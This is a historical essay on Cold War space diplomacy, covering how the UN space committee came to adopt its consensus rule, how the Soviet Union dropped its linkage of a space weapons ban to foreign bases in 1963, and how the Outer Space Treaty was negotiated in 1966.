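The ad hoc committee first met on 6 May 1959, according to *United Nations and Space Research* (1959), a bulletin of URSI, the international radio science union. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia boycotted it. India and the United Arab Republic also stayed away, to avoid seeming to take sides. The American delegation brought a draft report. A working group of five friendly states spent twelve days on it, and the thirteen members present approved the result.

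The boycott therefore gave Washington the report it wanted, but the report was of limited use because one of the two countries that could launch satellites had taken no part in it.

### A committee that could not start

In October 1959 the Soviet Union proposed an international conference on space. According to the press report *Outer Space Talks*, Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, welcomed what he called a "new departure in Soviet policy". But Vasili Kuznetsov, who also led the Soviet delegation at the Antarctic conference that autumn, said the Soviet stand on the committee had not changed.

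The two governments then bargained over a larger, permanent committee. Yugoslavia, Indonesia, Tunisia, Finland and several others appeared on lists of candidates and later dropped off. Van Eijk found that each superpower judged candidates partly by how they had voted on which government should hold China's UN seat. Resolution 1472 of 12 December 1959 created the committee now known as COPUOS, with 24 members. Four of the six new members were Soviet allies, and the other two were Austria and Lebanon.

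In the table, American allies are the NATO countries on the committee, Australia, the three Latin American members, Japan and Iran.

| Stage | Total | United States and allies | Soviet Union and allies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal, November 1958 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Resolution 1348, December 1958 | 18 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Resolution 1472, December 1959 | 24 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Resolution 1721, December 1961 | 28 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

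The Soviet Union had gained four allies on the committee but was still outnumbered by the Western group. If all 24 members voted, the Soviet side could only tie even with the support of every neutral state, and a tied motion fails. The Western group needed one neutral vote to win. The Soviet Union therefore wanted an agreement on officers and voting before any work began. The United States would not grant it a veto, and the committee did not meet in 1960.

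The committee finally met on 27 November 1961, about a month before its members' terms ran out, and did little beyond choosing officers. The three posts went to a neutral country, a Soviet ally and an American ally. Austria provided the chairman, Romania the vice-chairman and Brazil the rapporteur, who drafts reports.

### The argument over voting

The General Assembly's rules let its subsidiary bodies decide by majority, and several countries wanted to keep that rule. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 1211th Meeting* (1961), Peru's delegate called it a very serious matter to give any country a veto, however powerful. Two days later, Greece objected that a unanimity rule would make one state count for more than all the others together.

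The Soviet side opposed deciding space questions by majority vote. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 1213th Meeting* (1961), a delegate from Byelorussia, a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, accused the United States of trying to impose its will through an "obedient majority". He argued that acceptable decisions had to rest on agreement between the two countries with large space programmes. In practice he was right, since a resolution that the Soviet Union had voted against would not have changed what it put into orbit.

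India's delegate, C. S. Jha, sought a compromise between these positions. He said that majority resolutions would achieve little, but that strict unanimity would give every member a veto. He proposed that the committee not vote. The chairman would sum up any consensus, and if there was none, the committee would report the important differences to the General Assembly, which alone could take final decisions.

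The United States had prepared a milder formula, under which the chairman would declare that the members aimed to agree without needing to vote. James Plimsoll of Australia, who explained the formula on 5 December, said that Australia and others would accept it, but not a formal restriction from the outset or a right of veto that "might perhaps never be invoked".

The Assembly adopted Resolution 1721 unanimously on 20 December, enlarging the committee to 28 members and telling it to meet by the end of March. It also commended two principles to governments: that international law applies in space, and that space and celestial bodies are free for all states to use and "not subject to national appropriation". The United Nations (1961) asked the committee to study the legal problems that might arise and created a public register of launches.

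### "Without need for voting"

On 19 March 1962, the committee's Austrian chairman, Franz Matsch, said members had informally agreed to aim to conduct its work so that it could reach agreement "without need for voting", according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Second Meeting* (1962). He asked whether anyone objected and, when no one did, declared it decided. The agreement also covered the two subcommittees, one for legal questions and one for science and technology.

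Under this *consensus rule*, the committee adopts a decision without a vote if no member formally objects. Van Eijk describes COPUOS as the first permanent UN body to adopt the rule formally.

Matsch had only announced an aim, so the Assembly's ordinary voting rules still applied. The United States could therefore say that it had conceded no veto, but the Soviet Union got what it wanted in practice, because calling a vote against it would have broken the understanding on which it had agreed to take part.

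The United States became more interested in consensus as the UN grew. In 1958 it could usually count on a majority in the Assembly, but by the end of 1961 the UN had 104 members, many of them newly independent. The committee now had 28 members, and the Soviet group and the unaligned states together could outvote the Western group by 16 to 12, or by 15 to 12 without Albania, which was breaking with Moscow. Such a majority might have voted to ban military satellites. India proposed keeping all military activity out of space, while the United States wanted its reconnaissance satellites accepted.

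By 1973 American diplomats preferred the committee's way of working. In a cable that van Eijk quotes, their mission in New York noted that the committee made decisions only by consensus, and concluded that the United States had far more influence in the committee than in the Assembly over any enlargement.

### One state objects

Suppose 27 of the 28 members support a text and one does not. The result depends on the voting rule, which state withholds support, and whether it openly objects.

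| Rule | A small state objects | A superpower objects | A small state dislikes the text but stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Unanimous vote | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected, unless it votes in favour |
| Veto for the superpowers only | Adopted | Rejected | Adopted |
| Consensus | More talks | More talks | Adopted |

A unanimity rule requires every member to vote yes, but consensus requires only that no member object, so an absent state doesn't prevent agreement. A formal veto, like the one five countries hold in the Security Council, is a legal right of named states, and using it defeats the proposal. An objection in COPUOS usually leads to a break while diplomats look for new wording. If they find none, they drop the disputed sentence or leave it for the next session.

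A state that is unhappy with a text can also let it pass and put its reservation on record. According to a UN record of a meeting in the 1990s, Japan joined the consensus that approved part of a report, but asked the committee to review the following year whether one kind of meeting transcript was needed.

The rule protected any state that could object without losing much, which in the 1960s mostly meant the superpowers. Chad had the same formal right to object as the Soviet Union, but using it could lose Chad goodwill or aid, and the other states lost nothing if it stayed silent. If the Soviet Union objected, there was no point in going ahead without it.

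### What the rule produced

The superpowers were still slow to agree under consensus. By August 1962 the goodwill of the spring had partly faded, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Little Accord On Space Co-operation*, and the two countries disagreed over a Soviet nine-point plan for space law. In 1963 members spent three weeks arguing about whether the subcommittees should meet in New York or Geneva, and the dispute nearly ended the practice of consensus in its first full year.

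Consensus forced the two rivals to look for terms both could accept. The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to protect its companies, some of which were planning communications satellites. Inside Science's *To Boldly Go Where No Treaty Had Gone Before* (2017) describes the compromise, which allowed companies to operate in space but made governments responsible for what those companies do. Under majority voting, the Western group might have won this point, but the Soviet Union would then have had little reason to accept the rule.

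The Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space in December 1963 and the Outer Space Treaty three years later. Near-universal acceptance is the best argument for the method. Its drawback was that anything troublesome to either superpower tended to be left out. India had asked for a complete ban on military uses and for binding rules against contaminating the earth or other celestial bodies. According to van Eijk, the Americans and Soviets reduced the first demand to a vague reference in the 1963 preamble and cut the environmental language altogether.

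The committee now has more than 100 members, and any one of them can hold up a decision. It has not completed a treaty since the Moon Agreement of 1979, partly because of its size and partly because the large space powers have lost interest in new binding rules. In February 2025 its scientific subcommittee began a five-year discussion of how large groups of satellites interfere with astronomy. Members had agreed by consensus to put the subject on the agenda, which was much easier than agreeing to limit the satellites would have been.

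### Who was in the room

Van Eijk argues that exclusion made the agreements in COPUOS possible. Space lawyers often cite the committee as an example of open and equal lawmaking, which Van Eijk calls a "myth of inclusivity". The article covers who got a seat, who could attend, how the committee made decisions and who wrote the texts.

The main evidence on how seats were allocated is the committee's enlargement in 1961. The Western draft had offered places to Nigeria and Chad. Moscow apparently blocked Nigeria less than 36 hours before the vote, and someone changed the name to Sierra Leone by hand on the printed drafts. Diplomats consulted Ghana only hours before the vote, and it declined, so Morocco took that place. Soviet-aligned Mongolia joined Chad, Sierra Leone and Morocco as the fourth new member. The committee then admitted nobody until 1974, although dozens of colonies became independent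 in those years.

A seat was also less useful to a government with few diplomats. Adam Malick Sow was Chad's ambassador in Washington as well as its representative on COPUOS and both subcommittees. In June 1962 he attended the scientists' meeting in Geneva alone, then left two weeks early to prepare for the General Assembly. Chad made two speeches on space in the committee's first decade and was absent in 1966, when members negotiated the treaty. Sierra Leone spoke often in 1962 and 1963 but missed half of the legal subcommittee's meetings in 1966.

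Racial segregation in the United States made this worse. In 1961 only 5 per cent of the rental homes available in Washington were open to Black diplomats, which limited how many staff their embassies could house. Roadside restaurants in Maryland refused to serve Sow and a senior diplomat from Sierra Leone that year. Van Eijk does not accuse the State Department of exploiting segregation, and it is hard to say how much of the poor attendance segregation explains. Small foreign services and meetings called at a few weeks' notice might have been enough to cause it.

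The evidence on drafting is stronger. In 1963 American and Soviet diplomats negotiated the declaration of principles in secret for about six months, then showed it to their allies. The two sides agreed to oppose amendments from any "publicity-seeking neutral". According to the editors of the US State Department's published records, the final declaration included elements of an American draft paper. Yet the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, told the First Committee that the declaration came from public debate, not a secret agreement.

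Defenders of the committee reply that consensus protected weak states. Nandasiri Jasentuliyana, a former UN space official, credited it with letting small and developing countries take part in making space law. That overstates their role in the 1960s, given who attended and who wrote the drafts.

A better reply is that these countries had no stronger procedure available. India, the superpowers' most persistent critic on the committee, asked for consensus in December 1961 because it expected majority resolutions to achieve nothing. States without rockets could have outvoted the superpowers in the Assembly, but could not have made them comply. They also gained from the result, because the only two countries that could reach space in 1961 accepted that they could not own any of it or shut others out.

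This reply justifies consensus, but not keeping the committee at 28 members or negotiating in secret. The superpowers also adopted only part of Jha's plan. He had wanted unresolved differences to go to the General Assembly, where every state could speak, but the superpowers insisted on dry, factual reports that would not start a debate there. In 1964, India's delegate, Krishna Rao, asked for the report to mention his proposal that space be reserved for peaceful uses, but the draft left it out.

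## Separating a space weapons ban from foreign bases

COPUOS dealt with peaceful uses of space and left weapons to the disarmament talks. Those talks between the superpowers made no progress on space weapons for five years, because the Soviet Union would not agree to a ban unless the United States also closed its military bases abroad. In October 1963 the Soviet Union accepted a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit that did not mention bases.

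### The Soviet offer of March 1958

In January 1958 Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposing that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes and stop testing military missiles there.

The Soviet government published its own plan on 15 March. Its full title, as given by the Marxists Internet Archive, combined a ban on military uses of space with "the Elimination of Foreign Bases on the Territories of Other Countries" and cooperation in exploring space. According to The Press's *U.S. Rejects Soviet Offer On Bases* (1958), Moscow was especially concerned about American bomber bases in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. *Use of Outer Space* reported that by November the Soviet draft UN resolution also required states to launch rockets into space only under an agreed international programme.

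Dulles said that the Soviets were at last beginning to respond, but "not in a very acceptable form". Sir Leslie Munro of New Zealand, the president of the General Assembly, was glad that the Soviets wanted the UN to discuss space. Papers Past's *Control of Space* quotes him as saying that the question of overseas bases should not limit UN control of space.

The Soviet government replied to such criticism in a statement that the United Nations circulated in 1958, saying it had dismantled its postwar bases in other countries. But it also said it had reduced its forces in East Germany by 90,000 men, so it still had troops there.

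Washington wanted the UN General Assembly to declare that peaceful uses of space could be treated separately from disarmament, according to an American memorandum quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space*. The Western majority got its committee on peaceful uses that December, but the Soviet Union boycotted it, so the committee could not settle what to do about weapons.

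### Why Moscow wanted both together

In 1958 the United States had bombers at bases within a few hours' flight of Soviet cities and was arranging to put medium-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had no bases near the United States and few bombers that could reach it, so Soviet leaders were counting on long-range missiles, which spend most of their flight above the atmosphere.

Eisenhower's proposal would have stopped both the Soviet Union and the United States from testing those missiles. A strict ban would also have covered medium-range missiles, which rise briefly into space. But bombers and the shortest-range missiles stay in or near the atmosphere, so the United States could still have attacked with them from its foreign bases.

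The Soviet package would have removed that advantage, but Washington would not give up its foreign bases in return, because they also protected America's European allies. If both superpowers had withdrawn their forces to their own territory, the Soviet army would still have been close to West Germany, while the American army would have been across an ocean.

| What the two countries might have banned | Soviet loss | American loss |
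|---|---|---|
| All military uses of space | Long-range missiles, its main means of reaching the United States | Long-range missiles and reconnaissance satellites, but not bombers at foreign bases |
| All military uses of space, and foreign bases | Long-range missiles, and any bases in Eastern Europe | The bomber bases as well, and much of its ability to defend its allies |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Bombs in orbit | Bombs in orbit |

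A ban on bombs in orbit would not have affected missiles, which pass through space without going into orbit, so the Soviet Union would have had no military reason to demand the closure of foreign bases in return. Dropping the demand would still have meant giving up a useful subject for UN speeches and a concession it might win later. But keeping the demand left the United States free to put bombs in orbit.

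### Linkage inside the disarmament plans

In September 1959 Khrushchev proposed at the UN that all countries disarm completely within four years. Both superpowers then wrote plans for "general and complete disarmament", under which states would abolish their armed forces in stages. The Soviet draft of March 1962 repeated the exchange of 1958 on a larger scale. In its first stage, countries would destroy their missiles and bombers and close their foreign bases.

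The American outline of 18 April 1962 included a ban on orbital weapons of mass destruction in its own first stage and called for inspectors to check launches. A committee of eighteen nations in Geneva was supposed to turn the American and Soviet plans into one treaty. According to the committee's report to the United Nations, its American and Soviet chairmen submitted a working draft of the preamble that April.

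By this time the United States was also tying the issue to others, and would accept a ban on orbital weapons only as part of a much larger disarmament treaty. That spring Canada's foreign minister surprised the American negotiators by proposing a separate ban. American officials at first recommended opposing his proposal because it did not provide for inspections, as Buono (2025) shows in *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy.

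### Starfish Prime and the test ban

Both countries tested nuclear weapons in space while their diplomats were discussing how to keep such weapons out of it. On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 248 miles above the Pacific. The armed forces wanted to know how such explosions would affect missiles, satellites and communications. Buono counts nine nuclear tests in space, five American and four Soviet, of which Starfish Prime was the largest.

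On the Hawaiian island of Oahu, about 900 miles away, fuses blew and hundreds of street lamps went out. The damage in orbit lasted longer because the earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a belt around the planet, and satellites flew through it repeatedly. The radiation damaged the solar cells of at least six satellites, including the Soviet Union's Kosmos 5 and Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1. A few lasted only a quarter or a fifth as long as planned. A country that used such explosions to stop enemy missiles would therefore also damage its own satellites.

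Less than a month after Starfish Prime, Kennedy asked officials which of the remaining tests they could "throw out", because he worried that the radiation might endanger astronauts on the next manned flight and even the moon programme. He also saw little use in talking to the Russians about electrons in orbit while the United States was adding more.

Soviet officials condemned the test, although their own country had exploded two small bombs in space in October 1961. The Soviet Union set off two much larger ones a year later, during the Cuban missile crisis. One of these sent a current through the ground, starting a fire that burned down a power station.

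The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in space. The United States and Britain had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but they could not agree with the Soviet Union on how to detect them. According to an official history released by the LBJ Library (2025), Soviet negotiators would accept no more than three automatic seismic stations. In April 1963 the Western governments asked for seven, along with seven on-site inspections a year.

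The three governments avoided this problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They could monitor other tests with their own satellites, radars and other sensors, without entering another state's territory. Diplomats later called these tools *national technical means*. The final talks in Moscow then took only ten days.

This treaty showed that the two governments could sign a limited agreement if they dropped the part that needed inspectors. It did not stop anyone from putting a bomb in orbit, as long as the bomb did not explode.

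### Kennedy's two reviews

Kennedy had begun looking at space negotiations a year earlier, mainly to protect spy satellites. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (NSAM 156, 1962), he asked for a negotiating position that would avoid "the dangers of restricting ourselves" while leaving room for work on disarmament. He asked the State Department to organize a committee. A National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) summary lists members from the State Department, the Pentagon, the White House, the CIA, NASA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as well as the NRO's director.

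The National Security Council's policy followed on 10 July, the day after Starfish Prime. The State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) sets it out in seventeen points. Officials were to say "observation" or "photographic" satellites where possible, and avoid the word "reconnaissance". They were to study whether occasionally calling weather satellites "photographic" would help people get used to photography from space. They were also to reject any definition of peaceful uses that did not allow unlimited observation.

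In general, the United States would refuse to let anyone inspect its satellites before launch. Yet the last point upheld the American plan to inspect every launch under a general disarmament treaty. Inspectors checking satellites for bombs would also find any cameras on board. This contradiction did little harm while general disarmament was a distant prospect, but it would have been a serious problem in an agreement that both governments meant to sign soon.

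Kennedy asked whether a ban could instead depend on each country watching the other from outside. Raymond Garthoff, the committee's executive secretary, told him that this option had not had a "full appraisal", and Kennedy ordered one. On 5 September Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said publicly that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but warned that it would follow if the Soviet Union put them there.

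The Joint Chiefs opposed a separate ban. They thought bombs in orbit might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines, and that the Soviets could develop them in secret while the United States held back. They also did not want a precedent for arms control without inspection. The CIA worried that Moscow would try to add a ban on spy satellites.

Kennedy overruled them. On 2 October Carl Kaysen (1962), in *Memo to: The Secretary of State*, told the departments that the president had approved the recommendations in the report "A Separate Arms Control Measure for Outer Space". The decision, NSAM 192, ended the American policy of tying a ban on orbital weapons to general disarmament.

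Moscow was not ready to drop its own condition. On 17 October, the day after Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba, Adrian Fisher of the arms control agency approached Gromyko, the foreign minister, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington. They replied that the United States would also have to remove its bases in Europe and Asia.

### From refusal to resolution in a year

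The missile crisis made arms control more urgent in Washington, and State Department planners put the orbital ban back on their list for talks with Moscow. In June 1963 Mexico proposed a draft treaty against nuclear weapons in space. On 19 September, Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government was ready to ban them "here and now".

Soviet diplomats linked the offer to the Cuban crisis and the test ban. In a speech to the Assembly, published in the United Nations' *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the Soviet delegate called the crisis the most dangerous since the Second World War and said governments should draw "the correct lessons" from both events.

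Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, was in less of a hurry. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, he feared that quick agreements on smaller subjects would create an illusion of progress while Berlin, Laos and Vietnam remained unsettled. But he thought it useful to find particular matters on which the two countries could agree. The department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 10, between Rusk and Gromyko* records that he compared disarmament to an infantry advance, in which some soldiers deal with a pocket of resistance while the others keep moving. Linkage would instead delay agreement on every subject until the hardest one was settled.

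Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement. Kennedy preferred a General Assembly resolution, which he did not have to take to Congress, and American officials settled on a resolution. The State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* lists the other conditions. Washington and Moscow would agree on the text beforehand and reject any amendment that either disliked. Each would make its own statement in support, and the American statement would allow the United States to ask for verification later or to withdraw.

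American and Soviet diplomats drafted the text with diplomats from a few other countries, and Mexico introduced it. The Assembly adopted it by acclamation as Resolution 1884 on 17 October 1963, exactly a year after the Soviet refusal. The resolution called on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space, and not to help others do so.

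The resolution was not legally binding. Rusk called it the bottom of a "ladder of 'obligations'" and told colleagues not to say publicly that it imposed no obligation, because the Soviets would pick that up. Moscow later treated it as a commitment of a kind. In a conversation recorded in an NRO file, the Soviet ambassador said his government strictly observed the resolution, on the understanding that other states did the same. The Americans had suggested that Moscow say so publicly, and now asked whether they could use what he had told them. The ambassador had no instructions, but he assumed they could say the Soviets had told them that Moscow was upholding the resolution.

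### Why Washington did without inspection

In 1962 the Joint Chiefs complained that a ban would lack inspection. A year later William Foster, head of the arms control agency, reported that the Chiefs opposed accepting inspection in this case. The record of the meeting does not include their reason, but it was probably that inspection would have been mutual, so Soviet officials could have examined American satellites on the launch pad.

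Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, explained why the ban could work without inspections. There were still few objects in orbit, he said, and another 100 to 500 would be cause for worry. His argument assumed that a force large enough to matter would be hard to overlook. American radars might not reveal a single satellite's purpose, but one hidden bomb would add little to the missiles the Soviet Union already had.

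Wiesner's check depended on keeping the ban simple. The Joint Chiefs preferred to ban "weapons of mass destruction" and leave the exact meaning open, because they had wanted to reserve the right to orbit small nuclear weapons, perhaps for use against missiles. Wiesner objected that if large numbers of nuclear-armed defence satellites were lawful, seeing many satellites would no longer be a warning. Rusk said the United States "had better not go into the arrangement at all" if it could not say yes when asked whether the phrase covered all nuclear weapons. General Hamlett, who represented the Chiefs, agreed.

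The Americans did not rely entirely on Soviet good faith. In August 1963 Kennedy gave top priority to Program 437, an air force project for attacking satellites with rockets launched from the ground. The resolution did not prohibit this, because such a weapon would not be stationed in space.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* adds a political motive. Soviet nuclear weapons constantly passing overhead would have caused political trouble for the administration even if they were militarily unimportant. A declaration that kept them out of orbit was therefore worth having, provided it did not restrict American spy satellites.

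### How spy satellites became acceptable

Sputnik had made it hard for Moscow to object to satellites passing overhead, but Soviet diplomats still objected to satellites with cameras. Their 1962 draft principles for space law would have banned using satellites to gather intelligence about other countries. American officials answered that a military satellite could still be peaceful. They thought the important distinction was between aggressive uses of space, such as carrying bombs, and uses that threatened nobody, such as taking photographs.

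The Soviet Union had been recovering photographs from its own reconnaissance satellites since 1962, and by the summer of 1963 its complaints about satellite reconnaissance were fading. At the meeting on 8 October, a CIA official named Marengo asked whether Moscow would agree not to debate other uses of space. Rusk thought it would. He said the Soviets seemed to be "tacitly accepting reconnaissance activities" and carrying them out themselves. Marengo said this had been the CIA's only problem with the ban.

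Neither government put this acceptance in writing. Resolution 1884 does not mention cameras, which suited both governments because the Soviet Union did not have to admit that it had changed its mind and the United States did not have to confirm publicly what its satellites were doing. The Soviet Union also remained free to object again, although it would then have been objecting to something it did itself.

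### Why Moscow changed its mind

A sceptical explanation is that neither country gave up anything it wanted. Bombs in orbit were expensive and less accurate than missiles, and in 1958 the Pentagon had forbidden the air force to include them in its plans. This explanation fits American policy fairly well but Soviet policy less well, because in 1962 the engineer Sergei Korolev began developing a rocket that would carry a warhead part of the way round the earth. It could approach the United States from the south, where there were no early-warning radars.

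Soviet engineers continued this work with a different rocket after 1963, but they never put a warhead in orbit. The resolution restricted Moscow less than it might seem, because Moscow could develop the rocket and even parade it through Red Square without breaking the ban.

Buono argues that both governments agreed partly because the Cuban crisis had frightened them and they feared that bombs in orbit would start an unpredictable contest of weapons and countermeasures. He attributes the Soviet change of position on reconnaissance partly to the growing usefulness of Soviet satellites. He also thinks the Soviet government slowly realized that secrecy was doing more harm than good, since the Americans often overestimated Soviet military strength.

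These reasons are plausible, but the American records are better evidence of what American officials thought than of what the Soviet leadership wanted. Even Rusk gave his view of Soviet policy on reconnaissance only as an impression.

In October 1962 the proposed ban already did not cover missiles, and Soviet satellites were already taking photographs, yet Gromyko still tied the ban to foreign bases. The narrower ban and the satellites alone therefore cannot explain why the Soviet position changed in 1963. Something that happened in between must have contributed, and the missile crisis and the test ban are the obvious candidates.

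The crisis may also have directly weakened the Soviet demand for the removal of foreign bases. As part of the settlement, Kennedy privately assured Khrushchev that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the United States had removed them by the end of April 1963. This met a small part of what Moscow had been asking for since 1958, although the bomber bases remained. We can only guess whether Soviet leaders saw any connection with the space talks.

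## Writing the Outer Space Treaty

The diplomats who wrote the Outer Space Treaty in 1966 already had most of its principles. In December 1963 the UN General Assembly had unanimously adopted a Declaration of Legal Principles for space (Resolution 1962), two months after calling on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Neither resolution was legally binding. The treaty turned both into law and added rules for the Moon, taken largely from the Antarctic Treaty.

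### The Declaration and the Antarctic model

The 1963 declaration went further than the Assembly's 1961 principle against national appropriation, because it also ruled out gaining title "by means of use or occupation" (Dembling and Arons, *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, 1967). On earth, occupation was the usual way for a state to acquire land that nobody owned. Lawyers had already discussed whether the Soviet Union gained any rights when one of its probes struck the Moon in 1959 carrying Soviet emblems. It never claimed any, and under the 1963 wording even a permanent base would give it none.

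The other model was the Antarctic Treaty. In September 1960 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that countries had just put Antarctica off limits to military preparations and could do the same in space, where no nation had vested interests yet. He proposed that states make no claims to celestial bodies, keep warlike activities off them, and put no weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He also proposed that the UN verify every launch.

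In March 1958, Admiral Burke warned on behalf of the Joint Chiefs that the Antarctic arrangement might become a precedent for other places. Two and a half years later, President Eisenhower proposed extending it to the Moon.

The negotiators of 1966 copied some of the Antarctic clauses almost word for word.

| Subject | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | The whole treaty area | Celestial bodies only |
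| Forbidden activities | Any military measure, such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests | Bases, installations, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests on celestial bodies |
| Soldiers | Allowed for research or other peaceful purposes | The same |
| Science | Freedom of investigation, with cooperation | The same |
| Territory | Existing claims frozen, new ones barred | No claims at all |

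The rule on territory could be much simpler than the Antarctic claims freeze. Nobody had claimed the Moon, so a single sentence was enough.

### Two drafts on the same day

On 7 May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies. He said he wanted to be sure that astronauts of every country could freely do research there (Johnson, 1966, *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty*). Four days later Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, gave his Soviet counterpart a list of twelve points. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 30 May with four quite similar principles.

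Both governments had reason to hurry. A Soviet probe had made the first soft landing on the Moon in February, an American one had followed in June, and both countries were preparing to send people there.

On 16 June each government submitted a full draft. The American text, in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), covered only celestial bodies. It would have banned weapons of mass destruction "on or near a celestial body", but such weapons in orbit round the earth would still have been covered only by the non-binding resolution of 1963. The Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The American government probably thought a narrow treaty was safer because it made no new rules for the orbits that American spy satellites used.

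The two sides agreed to start on 12 July, as the Americans wanted, and to meet in Geneva, as the Soviets wanted. All 28 members of the COPUOS legal subcommittee took part, and Manfred Lachs of Poland chaired.

The negotiators immediately faced the question of whether the treaty should cover all of outer space or only celestial bodies. Dembling (1997), a member of the American delegation, recalled in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* that several unaligned and pro-Western countries joined the Soviet allies in preferring the broader Soviet draft. They argued that some of the proposed articles would hardly work if they applied only to celestial bodies. A duty to rescue astronauts, for example, would make little sense if it applied only after they had landed on the Moon. The United States accepted the broader scope, and in return the Soviet delegate offered to consider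 American points that were missing from his own draft.

By 4 August the subcommittee had agreed on eight or nine articles (delegates gave different counts). Platon Morozov, the Soviet delegate, and Goldberg each claimed most of the credit. Morozov said that the United States had resisted a binding agreement for years and that the drafting could have begun in 1963.

### Who gave way

| Dispute | American position | Soviet position | Result |
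|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Celestial bodies | All of space | All of space |
| Reports on activities | Compulsory | Voluntary | As far as "feasible and practicable" |
| Visits to lunar stations | At any time | By agreement and reciprocal | Reciprocal, with advance notice |
| Tracking stations | Separate agreements | Equal treatment for all parties | Equal consideration, then separate agreements |
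| Military equipment on celestial bodies | Allowed for peaceful purposes | Banned | Allowed if necessary for peaceful exploration |
| Who may join | UN members and certain others | Every state | Every state |
| Settling legal disputes | The International Court | No agreement with the American approach | No article on the subject |

In Geneva, Goldberg argued for a legal obligation to report the results of space exploration, because countries without rockets could not benefit if the space powers were free to keep the results to themselves. Sweden and Italy also wanted an obligation. The Soviet delegation accepted that states should report, but only voluntarily. In September the United States offered to require reports only "to the extent feasible and practicable", a phrase close to one in the Antarctic Treaty's article on scientific exchange. The United Arab Republic asked that reports go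 to the UN Secretary-General, who would pass them on immediately, and both sides accepted this. Dembling thinks the fairest reading of the result is that reporting is voluntary, largely as the Soviet Union had wanted, though a state that chooses to report must do so promptly.

The Soviet delegates accepted soldiers on the Moon but objected to military equipment, because they feared that a government could bring in weapons by calling them research equipment. Goldberg replied that military programmes had developed the rockets that carried astronauts. The Soviet side also wanted the ban to mention "installations" as well as bases and fortifications. According to Dembling, the Americans accepted that word, and the Soviets accepted equipment needed for peaceful exploration. The equipment question was among the last points the two governments settled.

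The American draft contained a membership test that, like the one for Antarctica, would have excluded communist China and East Germany. This time Washington gave way and accepted a treaty open to every state, on the understanding that a government's accession would not mean American recognition of it. Dembling attributes the change to the treaty's very wide coverage. China had also exploded its first nuclear bomb in 1964, so a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit would be more useful if China could join.

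### The fight over tracking stations

A country needs stations around the world to follow its spacecraft, because a single station cannot track a satellite below the horizon. By 1966 the United States had tracking agreements with 23 countries, according to Morozov. The Soviet Union had far fewer places to build stations. Its draft treaty would have required a country that gave tracking facilities to one party to give the same facilities to all the others.

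Under the Soviet proposal, if Australia had let the Americans build a station, it would have had to offer Moscow an equivalent one, whatever it had received from Washington in return. A country that had helped nobody would have owed nothing, and the Soviet Union would not have had to open stations on its own soil that it used only for its own programme. Goldberg said that this "put a premium on non-co-operation", according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966). He also pointed out that the number of space powers was growing, so host countries could not know how many requests they would have to meet.

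Morozov answered that the American position was the unequal one, because the treaty would make the Soviet Union share information it had spent a great deal to obtain, while other parties could refuse it tracking sites. He had a point about the imbalance, but correcting it would have put the burden on third countries. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Italy, Japan and others said that the location, staff and cost of a station were matters for the two governments involved.

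The disagreement nearly stopped the treaty. When talks resumed in New York on 12 September, the United States softened its demands on reporting and visits, but Morozov replied that tracking was the "key" issue and that Moscow would insist on it. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* record Goldberg telling the National Security Council on 15 September that he had offered joint tracking stations in both countries and the Russians had refused. He thought they either did not want a space agreement during the Vietnam War or planned to produce one later in the General Assembly and take the credit. The New York session ended without agreement on 16 September.

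The Soviets shifted their position within three weeks. UNOOSA, the UN's space office, lists a revised Soviet draft dated 4 October in its collection of negotiating records. *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* reports that around the same time Soviet diplomats brought Goldberg proposals that went "a long way to meet our requirements". After talking to Gromyko, Goldberg had feared that the Soviets would make the treaty depend on other matters, but he now believed that they wanted a good atmosphere for Gromyko's meeting with Johnson on 10 October.

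Under the final Article X, a government only has to consider requests for tracking "on a basis of equality". Any station still requires an agreement between the two countries. The Soviet Union therefore gave way almost completely on the issue Morozov had called the key one. Its reasons are uncertain. The approaching meeting with Johnson explains the timing better than it explains why the Soviet Union had insisted on the point.

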